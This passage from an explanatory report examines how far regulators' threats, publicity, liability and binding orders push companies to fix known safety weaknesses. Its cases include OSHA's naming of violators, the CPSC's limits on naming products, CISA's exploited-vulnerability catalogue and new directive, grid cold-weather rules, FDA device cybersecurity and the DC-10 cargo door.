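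Fleckinger and Glachant acknowledge that the result depends on the set-up of their model. If the regulator can influence how strict the law is, but not its chance of passing, self-regulation makes no difference to welfare. Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell had reached the opposite conclusion about agreements in 2003, in a model where the regulator tries legislation first and then pays the company a subsidy to cooperate. Fleckinger and Glachant think their model better fits Europe and Japan, where a threat of legislation usually drives such agreements. They cite the European Commission's negotiated agreements with European, Japanese and Korean carmakers to reduce carbon dioxide emissions from new cars.

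A voluntary fix for a design weakness should be judged by how much of the danger it removes. A revised manual may be enough, or it may be a cheap way to make a redesign look unnecessary. The company's motive doesn't show which, because a company acting only to avoid regulation may still choose a good remedy.

### When companies believe the threat

A company has no reason to fear a mandate that the regulator would never impose. Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, worked out when such a threat is believable, using the example of farms whose fertiliser and manure run off into a river. The regulator can measure pollution in the river but cannot easily measure how much comes from each farm. It announces a target for water quality and lets the farmers choose how to meet it. If they miss the target, it will investigate each farm and impose a permanent tax on pollution in the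 river.

Under the right conditions, the farmers meet the target at the lowest possible cost and the regulator never has to collect the tax. One condition is that investigating the farms and imposing the tax must cost the regulator little compared with the benefit. Otherwise the regulator would not carry out the threat, and the farmers would know that in advance. The threat also has to continue after the farmers comply. If the regulator drops it once the river is clean, a farmer who can reverse the improvements has an incentive to do so the following year.

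Companies can also undo changes they made in response to warnings about products, and some changes are easier to undo than others. A manufacturer that has retooled its factory to make a safer valve is unlikely to go back to the old one. It could much more easily let a training programme lapse, or restore a software setting that customers had liked. If an agency closes its file as soon as the company promises a change that is easy to reverse, it gives up its leverage too early.

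The threat of regulation is somewhat weaker when it applies to a whole industry, because each company would like the others to pay for the improvements that would prevent regulation. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely, and Segerson and Wu found that it can persist even when the group meets its target. If the tax applied only to future pollution, the farmers might also miss the target, each expecting the others to do too little. A tax that also covered the period before the regulator acted could remove both problems, because nobody would save money by delaying. Most product rules apply only to future sales, which gives companies an incentive to delay. A recall is closer to the retroactive tax, since the manufacturer must pay for products it has already sold.

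These results are theoretical. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, reviewed both the models and the evidence, and noted that several scholars think voluntary schemes work best when backed by a strong threat. Segerson and Wu cite evidence that farmers changed their practices in American states that threatened regulation. But regulators can often measure pollution year after year, whereas a design weakness may do no visible harm until there is an accident. Regulators may therefore find it harder to tell whether a voluntary fix to a design has worked.

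NHTSA is a useful case because its threats have changed so much. Congress created it in 1966 mainly to write rules that would force carmakers to develop safer technology. According to Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), the agency had largely given up on this by the mid-1980s. Carmakers challenged its rules in court before they took effect, and the agency suffered devastating losses. Courts were much more favorable to recalls, so it turned to those. When it went back to writing rules around the turn of the century, it mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already fitting or planning to fit. Mashaw and Harfst include the rule on electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid, in this group.

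If that account is right, a carmaker that receives a recommendation for unfamiliar safety equipment has little reason to expect a mandate soon. NHTSA's many open disagreements with the NTSB are consistent with it, though they could have other causes. The history also complicates the preemption effect in the pollution models, where a company's voluntary action makes a law less likely. Once most carmakers had fitted a device voluntarily, NHTSA could more easily adopt a rule requiring it. Companies that already have the equipment may welcome the rule, because it makes competitors that don't have it pay for it too.

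The wider claim that US rule-making has stalled is disputed. Mashaw and Harfst cite statistical work that found little sign of it across the government as a whole, and they defend their own conclusion only for a particular agency. They also point out that NHTSA now publishes guidance and policy statements, including some on highly automated vehicles, that it describes as non-binding but says it might enforce through recalls. A manufacturer therefore has to estimate the chance of a recall, even though no rule requires it to follow the guidance.

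### What a warning adds to a lawsuit

An injured customer who sues for negligence must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and the company will often reply that it could not have foreseen the danger. That defence is hard to sustain if a government agency had described the danger in a letter to the company two years before the accident. The letter may also name a remedy the company could have adopted. A warning can therefore make an injury more expensive for the company without any change in the law. Many American states also allow punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a company consciously disregarded a serious risk. An ignored official warning may help a plaintiff prove that it did.

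The $10 million in the worked example might represent five future injuries, each costing $2 million more to settle because the company had been warned. The term would be close to zero for a flaw that rarely hurts anyone, even if the agency had described it clearly. It would also be small for a company with few assets, because plaintiffs cannot collect more than the company has.

Fixing the flaw can reduce a company's liability especially sharply if the law sets a clear standard of care. Segerson and Wu describe a negligence rule as one under which a party pays damages only if its care falls below the standard. An agency's recommendation may help a court set that standard, but it does not bind the court, and a company could argue that the agency asked for more than reasonable care requires.

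Official warnings can create duties before anyone sues. A manufacturer that knows of a safety defect in a vehicle part must report it to NHTSA, and a manufacturer of household goods must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) about a defect that creates a substantial risk of serious injury. A detailed warning makes it harder for a company to claim later that it did not know there was anything to report.

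Liability can also discourage a fix, because injured customers learn from a recall that the product may have been to blame. The *L* in the inequality is therefore the liability a company avoids by acting, minus any liability it creates by acting. A company with many injured customers who have not yet sued could be better off staying silent for a while, although each new injury after the warning makes silence riskier.

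The pressure on a company to act also depends on which agency issued the warning. Plaintiffs cannot use the CSB's findings in suits for damages, though they might find company emails that discuss the report. This restriction helps the CSB discover weaknesses, but it probably also reduces the pressure on companies to correct them.

It is uncertain how much liability contributes to companies' decisions to act on warnings. Mashaw and Harfst suggest that product liability and market pressure would have spread some safety technologies through the car fleet even without NHTSA's rules. But they treat the two together. Separating them would require comparing companies that sold to the same customers but faced different risks of being sued.

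### What happened when OSHA began naming violators

The evidence on publicity is much better. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of American workplaces each year, and the fines are generally low. In 2009 OSHA began systematically sending press releases about the worst violators to local newspapers and trade publications. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 additional inspections would have.

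In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release when the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in three regions. It did not announce this threshold publicly. A workplace with penalties of $41,000 is probably much like one with penalties of $39,000, but OSHA was more likely to publicise the first. Johnson used a regression discontinuity design, comparing what happened after penalties just above and just below the threshold, to separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of being a bad employer.

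Johnson concentrated on other workplaces in the same sector and within 5 kilometres, whose managers were likely to see the coverage, and followed their inspections for three years. Johnson's earlier draft, *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), gives the calculation. OSHA's offices did not apply the penalty threshold strictly, so crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. Neighbouring workplaces had on average 0.45 fewer violations when the penalty was above the threshold. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of a press release, about 1.7 fewer violations. This is a 73% reduction from the average of 2.36 violations among neighbours of employers just below the threshold.

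Earlier research found that an OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. Reading about a neighbour's fine therefore appears to have reduced violations by one and a half to two and a half times as much as an inspection does.

Several checks support the result. When Johnson substituted false thresholds, the effect disappeared. Before 2009 it appeared only in the two regions that already used a $40,000 threshold. Workplaces in other sectors, even nearby ones, did not respond. Serious accidents also became rarer. Neighbours of an employer above the threshold had 0.13 fewer inspections prompted by a death or by several workers going to hospital, a drop of about 47% from the comparison group's average. That estimate is less precise than the one for violations because such accidents are uncommon.

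The draft estimated the equivalent at "at least 40" inspections, far below the published 210. It counted only the nearest workplaces and described the figure as a likely underestimate. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, says the effect continued, more weakly, up to 50 kilometres away. In 2022 slides, Johnson says workplaces in that larger area improved about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. The wider area probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates.

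Employers seem to have feared their workers' reaction most. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the published paper, reports that compliance improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak. Johnson found that violations not described in the press release fell at least as much as those that were. They should have fallen less if managers had instead been responding to what the coverage taught them about which rules OSHA was enforcing.

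Companies may also act to avoid losing customers. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks stopped buying from a maker of flavourings a week after OSHA publicised widespread violations there. A former head of OSHA recalled company lawyers telling him that their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with the fines being low.

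The 73% figure is not a reliable guide to the effect of warnings about product designs, because OSHA was publicising violations of binding rules, for which it had already imposed penalties, and readers could easily see who was at fault. A design warning often concerns a product that complies with every rule, and the manufacturer can say so. The figure also measures what other employers did to avoid similar publicity. The employers that OSHA named may have improved as well, but Johnson had few repeat inspections to study and calls the evidence for this suggestive.

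The part of the finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that publicity works only when it reaches people who can penalise the company. Parents can stop buying a cot, and an airline can question the manufacturer about a stabiliser before ordering an aircraft, but the airline's passengers mostly cannot. Business customers may notice that a software company has left a published flaw unpatched, while home users may not. For a hidden component that few people outside the trade know about, *S* may be very small even after a prominent warning.

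### Consumer products and the limits on naming a company

The CPSC can warn the public about a product without the manufacturer's consent, but Congress has made it difficult to identify the manufacturer. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act normally requires the commission to give a company 15 days before publishing information that would let people identify the company or the product. In a 2021 review of the commission's powers, the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) says the company can use that time to mark information as confidential, object to the release, prepare its own comments, or sue and ask a court to halt publication. If it sues, the commission must wait for the court to rule on that request.

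The commission can shorten the 15 days if public health and safety require it. The restrictions do not apply if the commission has reason to believe that the product breaks a safety rule, or has gone to court to have the product declared imminently hazardous. They therefore matter most for a new kind of product that no rule covers yet, where a warning may be the only protection.

Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play, an inclined infant sleeper, was such a product. When the company introduced it in 2009, nothing like it was on the market and the commission had no rule on how steep a sleeper could be. The Rock 'n Play was later linked to dozens of infant deaths. The commission issued an alert about inclined sleepers in general, but section 6(b) initially prevented it from naming the Rock 'n Play, so parents who owned one could have read the alert without realising it applied to them.

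Then the commission accidentally released some of its data to the magazine Consumer Reports, which published an article about the deaths. According to NAAG, the commission told Fisher-Price in writing that it intended to name the product. The company raised no legal objection. In April 2019, it announced a recall on the same day the commission made its statement.

The inequality fits these events well. A general alert spread any loss of sales across every manufacturer of inclined sleepers, while naming the product concentrated the loss on Fisher-Price. The article also gave injured families information they could take to a lawyer. But *S* and *L* rose together within a short time, and Fisher-Price may also have expected the commission to seek a compulsory recall next, so we cannot tell from this case which pressure was decisive. Ten years of sales under a voluntary industry standard had not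 led to a recall.

Officials disagree about how much harm section 6(b) does. Elliot Kaye, a former chairman of the commission, told Congress in 2019: "People die because of Section 6(b). It is that simple." Nancy Nord, a former acting chairman, said that companies do not control what the commission says and that the law does not require the commission to let them. Supporters also argue that the restrictions protect a company's reputation from inaccurate accusations, a serious concern because a mistaken warning can destroy a product as thoroughly as a correct one. NHTSA has no comparable limits, and a former acting head said its freedom to speak helped it obtain the recall of millions of Takata air bags.

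The commission's enforcement record makes the threat of a compulsory recall look weak. NAAG, citing the Government Accountability Office, reports that the commission helped arrange 131 voluntary recalls from 2016 to 2019 but brought only six administrative cases for compulsory ones between 2010 and 2020. Most of the recent cases took more than a year, and one took almost seven. A company that looked only at this record would put *p* close to zero.

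Yet companies agreed to about 33 recalls a year. Some probably acted to limit lawsuits or to keep their customers' trust. Others may have thought that the commission, though it rarely brings cases, would be likely to bring one against them if they refused, since it can concentrate its lawyers on the few companies that do. The low number of cases could mean either that the threat is empty or that it works well enough that few companies refuse.

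The commission also gives companies a reason to cooperate early. Under its Fast Track programme, a company that reports a defect and begins an acceptable recall within 20 business days avoids a preliminary staff finding that its product is hazardous. This lowers *F* in the inequality for those companies. The programme does not help with a company that denies there is a defect.

After the commission notified Amazon of hazardous products on its website, Amazon told buyers about some of the defects and gave them credit. In July 2021 the commission still brought a case against Amazon, arguing that it had neither adequately warned the wider public nor recovered and destroyed the products. Amazon replied that it had already done nearly everything the commission wanted. Companies that try to do just enough risk this kind of dispute because they have to guess how much the regulator will accept.

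In the earlier invented example with a 50% chance of a mandate, the risk of further demands could reverse the company's decision. Suppose that after the company spends its $40 million, there is still a 20% chance that the regulator will demand another $30 million of work. The expected cost of acting rises to $46 million, slightly more than the $45 million cost of waiting. A regulator can avoid this by stating in advance what it would accept, as long as it asks for enough.

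In June 2021 the staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform recommended repealing section 6(b), so that the commission could name dangerous products sooner, and letting it enforce a recall without lengthy litigation when a product posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also recommended requiring manufacturers to demonstrate that an infant product was safe before selling it if no mandatory standard covered it. This requirement would have applied to the Rock 'n Play before its first sale, when a redesign would have been cheapest.

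None of these pressures works well on a seller with no American office or assets. It can ignore a court order that nobody can enforce against it, and an injured customer may never collect damages. If a warning damages its brand, it can sell the same product under another name. Every term on the right-hand side of the inequality is then close to zero, so even a cheap fix may not be worthwhile. The commission has more leverage over an American marketplace that lists the product. It can also warn buyers directly, but they may keep using the product.

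## Advisory and binding warnings about the same weakness compared

The evidence on duties to reply did not compare similar recipients with and without a legal obligation. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has come close to providing such a comparison. Since November 2021 it has published a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are already using. Federal civilian agencies must fix these flaws by a set date, while everyone else may treat the catalogue as advice.

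### How CISA lists a flaw

Under *BOD 22-01*, the binding operational directive that created the catalogue, CISA lists a flaw only if it has a number in the public register of software vulnerabilities, reliable evidence shows that attackers have exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, usually an update from the software's maker. Few flaws qualify, since attackers have exploited less than 4% of those on record. CISA says it adds a flaw within 24 hours of receiving the evidence.

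The directive gave agencies six months to repair flaws assigned a CVE number before 2021 and two weeks for newer ones, and CISA could change either limit in an emergency. Most new entries from the spring of 2022 had a three-week deadline. An agency that cannot apply the remedy in time must take the equipment off its network, and CISA grants no waivers. The directive covers systems that contractors run for an agency, but not national security systems or certain military and intelligence ones.

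The directive is compulsory, but it did not penalise agencies that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Without a penalty, it falls short of a binding fix as defined here. It also applies to the software's users, not its maker, who has normally issued a remedy before CISA lists the flaw. So the catalogue can show whether a legal order gets people to install an available repair, but not whether one would get a manufacturer to redesign a product, which is usually harder.

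### Bitsight's scan of 1.4 million organisations

The best-known measurement comes from Bitsight, which sells cyber-risk monitoring and so benefits when customers worry about slow repairs. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, used the company's internet scans to follow 1.4 million organisations during 2023. The scans could detect 7,772 flaws, of which 195 were in the catalogue, about a fifth of its entries at the time. They were run from outside each organisation's network, so they covered its web and mail servers but very little of the software on its office computers.

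Organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws listed in the catalogue and 621 days to fix other flaws. This is the basis for the claim that listed flaws are fixed about 3.5 times faster. Nearly all these organisations were free to ignore the catalogue, so the figure mostly describes responses to advisory warnings.

It also exaggerates what the advice achieved. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample had the highest severity rating, "critical", compared with 30% of the others. Edwards found that organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times faster than unlisted critical ones. For flaws one grade lower, they fixed listed ones 1.8 times faster, and for medium-severity flaws there was almost no difference.

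Even those smaller ratios may not be due to the catalogue. Every listed flaw has a known remedy and known attackers, and an unlisted one may have neither. Among listed flaws, organisations fixed those used in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, 2.5 times faster than the others. Listing can't explain that difference, and fear of an expensive attack is the obvious candidate.

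Organisations met CISA's deadline for only about 40% of the listed flaws that Bitsight detected. The rate ranged widely, from more than 60% of cases for BlueKeep, a well-known Windows flaw, to only about 9% for a critical flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. For 16 of the 195 flaws, Bitsight never saw anyone meet the deadline. This is partly because of how Bitsight collected its data. It could not detect one of the 16 until September 2023, after prompt organisations had already fixed the flaw, so it counted only organisations that were late.

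### Where the 56% and the 63% come from

The study reports that federal agencies fixed 63% more listed flaws by the deadline than other organisations did. The company's press release, Bitsight (2024), says agencies were on average 56% more likely to meet the deadline. In news coverage, The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others* used the 63% figure, and Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate* used the 56% figure.

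A footnote in the study probably explains the discrepancy. It illustrates the calculation with a single category, critical flaws with a one-week deadline. Agencies fixed 53.6% of these on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%. The gap of 19.4 percentage points, divided by 34.2, gives the footnote's 56%. Whoever wrote the press release seems to have mistaken this example for the average, so 63% is the better figure for the study's overall result. (A third version, in Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*, has agencies fixing flaws "65% faster", which changes the meaning as well as the number. The study compared how often agencies met a deadline, not how quickly they worked.)

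Both percentages make the gap sound bigger than it is. The same footnote gives the average difference as about 15 percentage points. If 15 points is a 63% improvement, other organisations met about 24% of deadlines and agencies about 39%. These are rough estimates because averages across many flaws don't combine exactly. Both rates can be below the overall 40% because that figure counts every detection, which gives more weight to widespread flaws.

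By this estimate, the agencies missed more than half of their deadlines, despite a legal order that allowed no exceptions. Even in the footnote's example, they missed nearly half.

### How much of the gap is due to the order

Federal agencies could fix listed flaws faster than other organisations even without a legal duty. Many are very large, and Edwards found that organisations with more employees fixed these flaws faster. CISA also gives agencies a dashboard that marks listed flaws on their own equipment, whereas a company that only reads the catalogue has to find its vulnerable machines itself.

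State and local governments are a closer comparison to federal agencies than companies are, because they are public bodies that the directive does not bind. The government sector as a whole was among the slowest in Bitsight's data, and Edwards attributed this to state and local governments. Being public bodies evidently does not fully explain federal agencies' better record. But a town council usually has a much smaller computer security budget than a federal department, so money could explain some of the difference.

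According to CISA figures reported by SecurityWeek, the number of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. If the agencies would have achieved the same 31% drop without an order, 69 of every 100 long-exposed flaws would have remained. Only 28 did, so the order and the help that came with it would have removed about 59% of those 69.

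That estimate assumes the two groups were following the same trend beforehand, which nobody has shown. CISA was also evaluating its own programme. The Record quotes Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, describing the 72% as a fall in the percentage of listed flaws exposed for that long, which differs from a fall in their number. If he was right, the calculation applies to the percentages instead.

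Independent evidence is scarce. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) says CISA's mandates probably affected organisations, but reports little data to investigate this. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found faster repairs in regulated sectors such as healthcare and telecommunications, and attributes them to regulation without testing that explanation. However, Bitsight found healthcare organisations only average at fixing listed flaws, so it is uncertain whether regulated sectors do make repairs faster.

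The order probably makes agencies fix flaws sooner, since Bitsight's and CISA's comparisons both support this and the most similar group not bound by the order did badly. The 15-point gap is better attributed to the combination of the order, CISA's practical help and the agencies' size than to legal force alone.

### Agencies that miss binding deadlines

Federal agencies have done much worse with another of CISA's directives. In December 2024 CISA ordered them to adopt, by June 2025, secure settings for their cloud software, including a second proof of identity at login. Starks (2026) reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, found that 88 of 102 agencies had not adopted all the required settings. By February 2026 the number was still 78.

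An agency that adopted all but one of the settings counts as a failure in these figures, so they don't measure how much safer the agencies became. But the inspector general blamed the shortfall on CISA's lack of authority to require full and timely compliance. CISA can issue a binding order, but any penalty for ignoring it has to come from another part of government.

CISA may also struggle to tell which agencies have complied. Agencies report on listed flaws through a government-wide monitoring programme, but the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, says some have not fully implemented it. The records needed to judge the catalogue's success therefore have gaps.

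### More flaws, and a new directive

Organisations have since fallen further behind. The telecommunications company Verizon reported that they fully repaired 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. The share they left untouched rose from 12% to 16%. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) combines these figures with workload data from Qualys, a security company. The number of instances of listed flaws that Qualys tracked rose by 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. The median time to close a case stayed at nine days, but security teams reached a smaller share of cases.

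If Verizon's percentages applied to Qualys's instances, the number repaired would have risen from about 112 million to 137 million. The two companies may count slightly differently, so this only tentatively suggests that teams were doing more work and still falling behind. The figures don't separate federal agencies from everyone else, so they aren't evidence about the effect of legal force. The difference between Verizon's 43 days and Bitsight's 174 isn't evidence of progress either, because Verizon used detection records, many of them presumably from organisations that pay for scanning, while Bitsight looked at every organisation it could see from outside.

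CISA responded to the growing workload by asking agencies to treat fewer flaws as urgent. On 10 June 2026 it issued BOD 26-04, which replaced BOD 22-01 and an older directive on internet-facing systems. CISA (2026) says agencies must now repair high-risk flaws quickly and may defer low-risk ones. The deadline depends on four questions, set out by the law blog Inside Privacy:

- Can someone reach the equipment from the public internet?
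- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total or only partial control?

An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, and must also check whether someone has already broken in. A flaw that meets none can wait until the next major upgrade. Most other combinations of criteria have deadlines of 14 or 60 days, though Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) and SecurityWeek differ on which combinations have the three-day deadline. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA examined, 1% of flaws needed action within three days and 60% could wait for an upgrade.

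Federal agencies already face some very short deadlines. On Tuesday 27 October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* on an order about PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. A fair test of the new directive would require counting the flaws agencies fixed in each category, since a better overall on-time rate could simply reflect the longer deadlines for minor flaws.

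The new directive still binds only federal agencies, but some companies will have to follow similar rules if they want federal business. CISA told agencies to review their contracts with the firms that run their systems. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, announced that its rules on finding and repairing flaws would become mandatory by 7 December 2026 to match the directive. A cloud company can still refuse, but it would risk losing its federal customers, so it now has more sales to lose by waiting to repair flaws.

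Software makers are under much less pressure. Sistany argues that merely knowing about a flaw does not trigger any regulation that applies to them. Since September 2026, for example, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required a manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. A manufacturer that finds a flaw itself and decides not to fix it does not have to send this warning until someone else exploits the flaw. The act does not require manufacturers to repair flaws until December 2027.

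Sistany treats BOD 26-04 as an exception that shows such a duty would need an independent record of what the organisation knew. CISA keeps a public list and scans agencies' systems from outside, so an agency cannot easily claim ignorance. No outsider has a comparable view of a software company's internal list of known faults. When Bitsight's study came out, Goldstein made the related point that telling users to "patch faster" was unsustainable and that software companies had to design products with fewer flaws.

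### Winter preparation on the electricity grid

CISA's catalogue can be used to compare organisations that are bound by it with those that are not, at the same point in time. The North American electricity grid allows a comparison over time, because power companies were advised for years to take cold-weather measures that later became compulsory.

After a freeze in December 1989 knocked out power stations in Texas, the state's utility regulator recommended better protection against the cold. In February 2011 another freeze knocked out power stations, and the grid operator had to cut off customers in rotation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes technical standards for the grid, investigated. They found that the earlier recommendations had not been mandatory, that companies had let the precautions lapse,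 and that many of the generators that failed in 1989 had failed again. They made new recommendations on insulation, heating equipment and inspections before winter, and NERC followed up with a voluntary guideline.

In February 2021 a longer and colder freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. FERC and NERC found that frozen equipment was the largest single cause of generator failures. About four in five of the freezing failures happened at temperatures warmer than the lowest at which the owners had said their plants could run. Ten years of advice had not prevented these failures, although the weakness was well known and the remedies were ordinary.

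Binding rules followed quickly. Texas required generators to prepare for the next winter and allowed fines of up to $1 million a day. The first national standard on cold-weather preparation took effect in April 2023, and a stricter one, with requirements about the temperatures at which plants must be able to run, in October 2024. (NERC had begun work on the first before the 2021 disaster, after another cold spell in 2018.)

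A storm in December 2022 provides a rough test, because it struck when the Texas rule was in force and the national standard was not. Utilities in the south-eastern states had to cut off customers, while the Texas grid operator did not. The Texas rule probably helped, but a single storm can't show how much, because other factors may also have contributed. The cold in Texas was shorter and less severe than in 2021, the operator had started to keep more generators in reserve, and some of the failures elsewhere came from gas shortages.

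Some companies were slow to comply even with the Texas rule. In the rule's first winter, the state regulator's staff sought fines from several generating companies that had not filed their readiness reports on time. The late reports left the regulator unable to tell whether those companies' plants were prepared.

### Solar and battery inverters

NERC issued non-binding warnings about inverters for even longer. An inverter converts the direct current from a solar panel or battery into the alternating current the grid uses. In August 2016 a wildfire in southern California caused brief faults on transmission lines, and solar plants producing about 1,200 megawatts, as much as a large power station, cut their output. The plants were undamaged. Some inverters had misread the disturbance, and others were set to stop whenever the voltage dropped.

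NERC issued alerts in 2017 and 2018 recommending changes to the settings. Similar failures occurred near Odessa, Texas, in 2021 and, on a larger scale, in 2022. NERC then issued more alerts, including one in May 2025 at its highest level, "essential actions". Plant owners must acknowledge an alert at this level and report what they have done, but NERC still cannot penalise them for declining to make the changes.

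The owners had little financial reason to do more. A solar plant that shuts down for a few minutes loses very little revenue, but the shutdown puts everyone connected to the grid at risk. Changing a setting may be cheap, but the owner may need the manufacturer's help and new engineering studies, and some older inverters cannot do what NERC wants.

In October 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards, and in 2025 FERC approved one that requires inverters to keep running through brief disturbances. It is too early to say whether the standard works better than the alerts. It will not cover some plants, because NERC's standards apply only to owners that meet its size threshold, though NERC has lowered that threshold to include more of the smaller solar and battery plants.

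The inverter case is stronger evidence that advice failed than that binding rules work. The same kind of fault recurred for years after NERC described it and recommended a fix. But some owners changed their settings, and the number of solar plants grew rapidly over the same period, so more failures do not necessarily mean that a smaller share of owners followed the advice.

### Medical devices before and after 2023

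The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medical device may go on sale. For years its advice on protecting devices from hackers came mainly as guidance, published in 2014 for new devices and in 2016 for devices already in use. The guidance was not binding, but the FDA could ask about security when it reviewed an application, as part of its general duty to check that a device was safe.

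Warnings about particular products could still lead to repairs. In 2017 the FDA told patients and doctors that hackers within radio range could reprogram certain pacemakers made by Abbott, and the company issued new software for about 465,000 devices in the United States. The FDA treated this as a recall, though patients kept their pacemakers. Each patient had to visit a clinic for the update, and because the update carried a small risk, some doctors and patients could reasonably decide against it. The repair required Abbott's cooperation, but that did not guarantee that every device would be fixed.

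At the end of 2022, Congress made cybersecurity a legal condition of approval for medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and repairing flaws after sale, show that it has processes for keeping the device secure, and list the device's software components. The law took effect in March 2023, and from October the FDA was ready to turn away applications that lacked the required material.

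This gives the FDA a much stronger position than CISA has with federal agencies. CISA has to pursue an agency that misses a deadline, whereas the FDA can wait, because the manufacturer earns nothing from the device until it complies. The change in applications since 2023 can also be credited to the law with some confidence, at least as far as paperwork goes, because an incomplete application may not reach review.

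The law's effect on device safety is harder to show. A manufacturer can submit a good plan and later neglect it, and a list of components helps a hospital only if somebody checks it when a new flaw appears. Manufacturers were also improving device security before 2023, partly because hospitals had begun to ask about it before buying. A proper test would compare how quickly manufacturers repaired similar flaws in devices approved just before and just after the law changed.

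The law also leaves out most of the equipment that hospitals already own. The new conditions apply when a manufacturer submits an application, so a pump or scanner approved in 2015 can stay in use without meeting them unless the manufacturer changes it enough to need a new review. Hospitals keep such machines for ten years or more. The FDA still relies mainly on guidance, warnings and recalls for these older devices. A hospital that learns of a flaw in one may have to choose between disconnecting a machine its patients need and continuing to use it.

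## Regulators that can order a fix but only advise it

The FDA could order manufacturers to recall some of those older hospital machines. US law allows this once the agency finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious injury or death, but the agency has seldom used the power and usually asks the manufacturer to act. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and cars must also make a particular finding before issuing an order, and some findings are much harder to make than others.

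### What each agency has to find

The FAA may issue an airworthiness directive when it finds that an unsafe condition exists in an aircraft, engine or part, and that the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type. The rule doesn't mention cost, and it requires both findings whether the FAA is ordering a ten-minute inspection or a redesign.

Under its "backfit" rule, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can generally impose a change on an existing plant only if the change would substantially increase public protection and the benefit justifies the cost. The NRC does not have to consider cost if it decides that the plant needs the change to provide "adequate protection" or to comply with requirements that already apply to it. Whether a fix is compulsory can therefore depend on how the NRC classifies the weakness.

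To order a recall, NHTSA has to find a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It first publishes an initial decision and lets the manufacturer dispute it in writing or at a public meeting. If the agency then makes a final decision that the defect exists, it must order a recall, according to NHTSA's *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators Contain a Safety*. By law, it cannot confirm a defect and merely recommend a repair, so if it has doubts about a recall, it has to stop before the final decision. If the company defies the order, the government must be ready to prove the defect in court.

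### The DC-10 cargo door

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a wide-body airliner, entered service in 1971. Its rear cargo door opened outwards, so the air pressure inside the aircraft tended to push it open in flight. An electric actuator closed hooked latches on the door around rollers on the sill. When the actuator extended fully, it turned the latches past their centre point, so that pressure on the door could no longer force them open. A ground worker then pulled down an outside handle, which slid locking pins behind the latches and shut a small vent door.

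The designers expected the pins and the vent to show when the actuator had stopped short. The half-closed mechanism would block the pins, the handle would not go down, and the open vent would keep the cabin from pressurising. But the linkage was so weak that a worker who pulled hard enough could bend it, stow the handle and close the vent while the pins were still out of place. The cockpit warning light could go out as well. The door then looked locked, although two bolts on the actuator's bracket were carrying the load.

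The cabin floor was also weak. Control cables for the tail and the rear engine ran through its beams, and the vents between the cabin and the cargo hold were too small. If the hold suddenly lost pressure, the air in the cabin would push the floor down onto the cables.

Both weaknesses became apparent on 12 June 1972, when an American Airlines DC-10 that had just left Detroit lost its rear cargo door at about 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Part of the floor collapsed and damaged the controls, and the pilots landed partly by varying the thrust of the two engines they could still control. All 67 people aboard survived. The worker who had closed the door told investigators that it had been difficult to close.

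NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor* (1973) records that on 30 May, thirteen days before the accident, the manufacturer issued a service bulletin recommending heavier wiring because three airlines had reported actuator failures. The bulletin gave flight delays as the reason for the change. American had not made the change, and no directive on the cargo doors required it to.

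In July 1972 the NTSB asked the FAA to require two changes. One was a lock that would make it impossible to stow the handle and close the vent unless the pins were fully engaged. The other was a set of relief vents to reduce the pressure on the floor if the hold burst open.

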